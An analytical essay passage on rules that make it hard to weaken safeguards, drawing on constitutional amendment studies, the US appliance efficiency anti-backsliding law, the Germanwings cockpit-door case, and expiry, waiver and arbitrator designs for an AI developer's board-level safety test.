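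The political scientists Tom Ginsburg and James Melton later questioned how much the formal rule matters. In *Does the Constitutional Amendment Rule Matter at All?* (2014), they argued that the rule predicts change less well than "amendment culture", the attitudes people share about whether amending a constitution is desirable. They measured this culture by how often a country had amended its previous constitution. Across 790 current and past constitutions, none of their measures of the formal rule had a statistically significant effect.

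Tarabar and Young (2019), in *What Constitutes a Constitutional Amendment Culture?*, studied up to 128 constitutional periods in 54 countries. They too note that measures of rigidity often do not correlate with amendment rates, and sometimes correlate in the opposite direction from the one expected.

Tsebelis (2021), in *Constitutional Rigidity Matters*, objects that Ginsburg and Melton's measure of culture really measures past amendments. If a strict rule kept amendments rare under both the old constitution and the new one, the calculation would count the rule's effect as an effect of culture. Their sample also includes dictatorships, where a ruler can ignore the constitution and we can learn little from the formal threshold.

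He therefore studied only the constitutions in force in 94 democracies in 2013, and measured rigidity by the majorities and institutions that must agree to an amendment. The average country passed amendments in about one year out of four. Where rigidity was one standard deviation higher, the amendment rate was a third of a standard deviation lower, or about one fewer amendment every 16 years. The association is real but modest, and about nine tenths of the variation between countries remains unexplained.

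Tsebelis's more useful finding is that countries with rigid constitutions consistently made few important amendments, while those with flexible ones varied widely, some making many and others almost none. A high bar keeps change rare, but change can also be rare without one. The pattern was strongest for the amendments that country experts rated most significant.

Britain's constitution is stable even though it has no formal bar to amendment. Contiades and Fotiadou (2016), in *The Determinants of Constitutional Amendability*, attribute this to a political culture in which leaders restrain themselves. They also describe Greece's requirement for a general election between the two parliamentary stages of an amendment, which was meant to let voters take part in the decision. Greeks usually vote on the parties' wider programmes, so the election delays the change but gives voters little say in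 it.

The same percentage threshold can be harder to meet when more people vote. Dixon and Holden (2011), in *Constitutional Amendment Rules*, imagine legislators who decide by tossing a coin under a two-thirds rule. With three legislators, a proposal passes half the time; with 12, it passes 19% of the time; and with 100, less than 1%. In a larger group, the share voting yes is usually closer to half, so a two-thirds majority is less likely to occur by chance. A company that enlarged its board but kept a two-thirds rule would therefore make change harder.

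Dixon and Holden tested this on real legislatures with 4,372 yearly observations from 41 American states. They report that states with larger legislatures amended their constitutions less often. When they used only each state's overall total, the result was weaker and not statistically significant. In that analysis, a typical increase in the size of the lower house was associated with 0.14 fewer amendments a year, compared with an average of 1.37. States with larger populations amended more often, which Dixon and Holden had not predicted.

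None of these studies measures whether the missing amendments would have been good or bad. A country with few amendments may have avoided many mistakes or failed to correct many. Most of the rules they cover set the same bar for strengthening and weakening changes. The studies support the view that a high bar has some effect and that the attitudes of the people who apply it probably matter as much.

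In earlier work with Zachary Elkins, Ginsburg and Melton found that constitutions that were easier to amend generally lasted longer, although very flexible ones were more likely to be replaced. This fits what happened to the Articles. But as Tsebelis points out, they measured flexibility by how often a constitution was amended, and they again included dictatorships.

### Appliances that may not become less efficient

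American law on household appliances has included a one-way ban since 1987. The Department of Energy, which sets minimum efficiency standards for products such as refrigerators and air conditioners, may tighten a standard if the change is technically feasible and economically justified, but it can't adopt an amended standard that lets a product use more energy or be less efficient, however strong the case for doing so. Congress can still loosen a standard.

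The main test of the ban came after a change of president. On 22 January 2001 the department published a rule, completed under President Clinton, that raised the minimum rating for central air conditioners from 10 to 13. An air conditioner rated 13 uses 23% less electricity than one rated 10 for the same cooling. The new Bush administration postponed the rule's effective date and in 2002 set the minimum at 12 instead. It argued that the stricter standard had never taken effect, so 12 was an increase from 10, not a reduction from 13.

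Environmental and consumer groups and several states sued. In January 2004 a federal appeals court in New York ruled in *Natural Resources Defense Council v. Abraham* that publishing the rule had already fixed the new minimum. The department could not go back to 12, and the standard of 13 applied from January 2006. If the court had accepted the government's argument, each new administration could have suspended its predecessor's latest standards and then lowered them. The parties disagreed about which standard was the baseline, which any ban on weakening has to define.

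Later officials tried changing the product categories instead of the limits. The law lets the department set a separate standard for products with a distinctive feature that buyers value. In 2020, after a petition from the Competitive Enterprise Institute, a free-market advocacy group, it created a class for dishwashers whose normal cycle takes less than an hour. It did the same for fast washing machines and dryers. The existing limits would no longer apply to these machines, and the department had not yet set new ones.

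Supporters wanted manufacturers to be free to make faster machines, and they blamed efficiency rules for making dishwashers run for two hours or more. Opponents objected that a manufacturer might escape the limits by shortening the cycle. Both could be right, because a separate class for a useful feature can correct a standard that fits some products badly, but a class with no limit removes protection that the ban was supposed to preserve.

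The Biden administration abolished the new classes in 2022. In January 2024 another federal appeals court, in New Orleans, ruled that the administration had not properly justified this and told the department to reconsider. The text of the ban stayed the same throughout, but what it protected depended on how officials divided the products into classes.

The ban does little to restrain Congress, which in May 2025 cancelled several recent appliance rules, including one for tankless gas water heaters, by simple majorities under the Congressional Review Act. That act also bars an agency from reissuing a cancelled rule in substantially the same form unless a new law allows it. The department therefore now faces an obstacle to tightening the standards for those products, in addition to the ban on loosening them.

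The same month, the department proposed to rescind or relax many other standards and to stop regulating some types of product. At the start of 2026, the ban was still law and most of these proposals had not been made final. The ban refers to an "amended" standard, and whether removing a standard counts as amending it is open to argument. If removal doesn't count, the department could abolish a rating of 13 but not lower it to 12, which would make little sense in a law meant to prevent backsliding.

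Over nearly four decades, the ban has stopped at least one clear reduction, and manufacturers have been able to invest in efficient designs with less fear that a rival will later be allowed to undercut them. But the ban also prevents the department from openly correcting a standard that is too strict. An official who believes a standard is mistaken has to create a new class, write a new definition or seek an act of Congress.

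### When the stricter rule causes the harm

A regulator can compare two efficiency ratings, but it may be impossible to tell which of two rules about locking a door is stricter without first specifying the danger they address.

After the hijackings of 11 September 2001, aviation authorities required airliners to have cockpit doors that intruders could not force open. Designers also planned for both pilots falling unconscious. On the Airbus A320, a crew member outside can enter an emergency code that unlocks the door after a short delay. But a hijacker might force someone to reveal the code, so a pilot inside can refuse entry with a switch that disables the keypad for several minutes.

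On 24 March 2015 the captain of Germanwings Flight 9525 left the cockpit during a flight from Barcelona to Düsseldorf. The co-pilot locked him out and deliberately flew the plane into a mountain in the French Alps. All 150 people on board died. The captain had tried to break down the door, but it was designed to withstand forced entry.

Letting the crew override the lock from outside would weaken protection against hijackers but strengthen it against a pilot who wants to crash the plane. An amendment rule based only on whether a change weakens security wouldn't clearly classify this one. Under Zhu's default for mixed changes, it would count as a weakening and face the higher bar, even if it prevented more deaths than it caused. The crash doesn't prove that an override would save lives overall, because nobody can count the hijackings that strong doors have deterred.

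European regulators didn't change the lock, but recommended that two people stay in the cockpit at all times, so that a flight attendant would replace a pilot who stepped out. This tightened one safeguard, but it also gave more people access to the cockpit and could keep the door open for longer while they changed places. In 2016 the regulators allowed airlines to decide whether to keep the practice after assessing the risks, and Lufthansa, which owned Germanwings, dropped it in 2017. Whether that weakened safety depends on whether one worries more about a pilot left alone or about wider access to the cockpit.

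AI companies face similar choices between secrecy and oversight, as Anthropic did when it let fewer employees see its full Risk Reports. A charter could require a proposal to state its effect on each main danger separately. A director then couldn't call the change "stricter" without giving those details, though the board would still have to decide how to weigh secrecy against oversight.

### Ways out of a rigid rule

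Drafters can reduce these drawbacks without letting every majority weaken a rule whenever it likes. One way is to give the rule an expiry date, after which it lapses unless someone renews it. A useless test then disappears even if two directors still want to keep it. Expiry dates can also make a strict rule easier to adopt, which is why Congress limited its second import duty to 25 years.

A good rule also lapses if its supporters can't win the renewal vote. In 1994 the United States banned many semi-automatic weapons for ten years, and the ban ended in 2004 because Congress didn't renew it. Opponents didn't need to pass a repeal. In the model with independent directors, a sound test that needs four votes for renewal has a 29% chance of lapsing at each vote, the same as its chance of being repealed under a simple majority rule, so it has only a 36% chance of surviving three renewals.

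A safer version lets the higher bar expire but keeps the rule in place. For example, after five years the board could change the test with four votes unless it had renewed the six-vote requirement, but the test would stay in force until the board changed it. A drafter who expects most mistakes to surface early might prefer to start with a low bar and raise it later, as Anthropic's charter did for its Trust.

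Temporary waivers deal with a narrower problem. If the only qualified laboratory closes for a month, the board could let a substitute run the test without rewriting the charter. The directors have to return to the permanent rule when the waiver ends. But a series of short waivers can become a permanent exception. American law allows the Environmental Protection Agency to waive certain fuel rules for up to 20 days in a supply emergency. Since 2022 the agency has renewed such waivers through whole summers so that filling stations could keep selling petrol with 15% ethanol, which the rules would otherwise restrict.

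Limiting the number of renewals would help, though even one waiver may be too many if the step it permits can't be undone. An air conditioner factory can return to the stricter standard next month, but a developer that publishes a model's weights during a one-week waiver can't get them back. Waivers therefore suit tests of internal systems much better than public releases of model weights.

A scheduled review makes people examine a rule at a time nobody chose for convenience. If the invented board reviews its test every January, a director can point out a fault without seeming to do so to help a launch. The appliance law requires the Department of Energy to reconsider each standard at least every six years. The department has often missed its deadlines, and states and advocacy groups have had to sue to enforce them. Even when a review happens on time, two directors may still be able to block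 its recommendation, and a regular date gives lobbyists time to prepare.

Suppose the charter includes a failsafe that lets six directors drop the test, or four with the consent of an independent arbitrator. If the arbitrator approves 80% of justified weakenings and 10% of harmful ones, 89% of justified weakenings pass and 4.6% of harmful ones do. A plain five-vote rule does worse on both counts, passing 85% of justified weakenings and 9.6% of harmful ones. These figures again assume that the directors vote independently.

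The result depends almost entirely on the arbitrator. One who approved 40% of harmful proposals would raise the total to 12.7%, more than under the five-vote rule, and directors who wanted to remove a good test would have good reason to seek such an appointment. The Germanwings crash shows the opposite weakness, because the emergency code was a failsafe for when the crew could not respond, but the person inside the cockpit could switch it off. The invented charter would have the same fault if the two directors blocking a change could also veto the choice of arbitrator.
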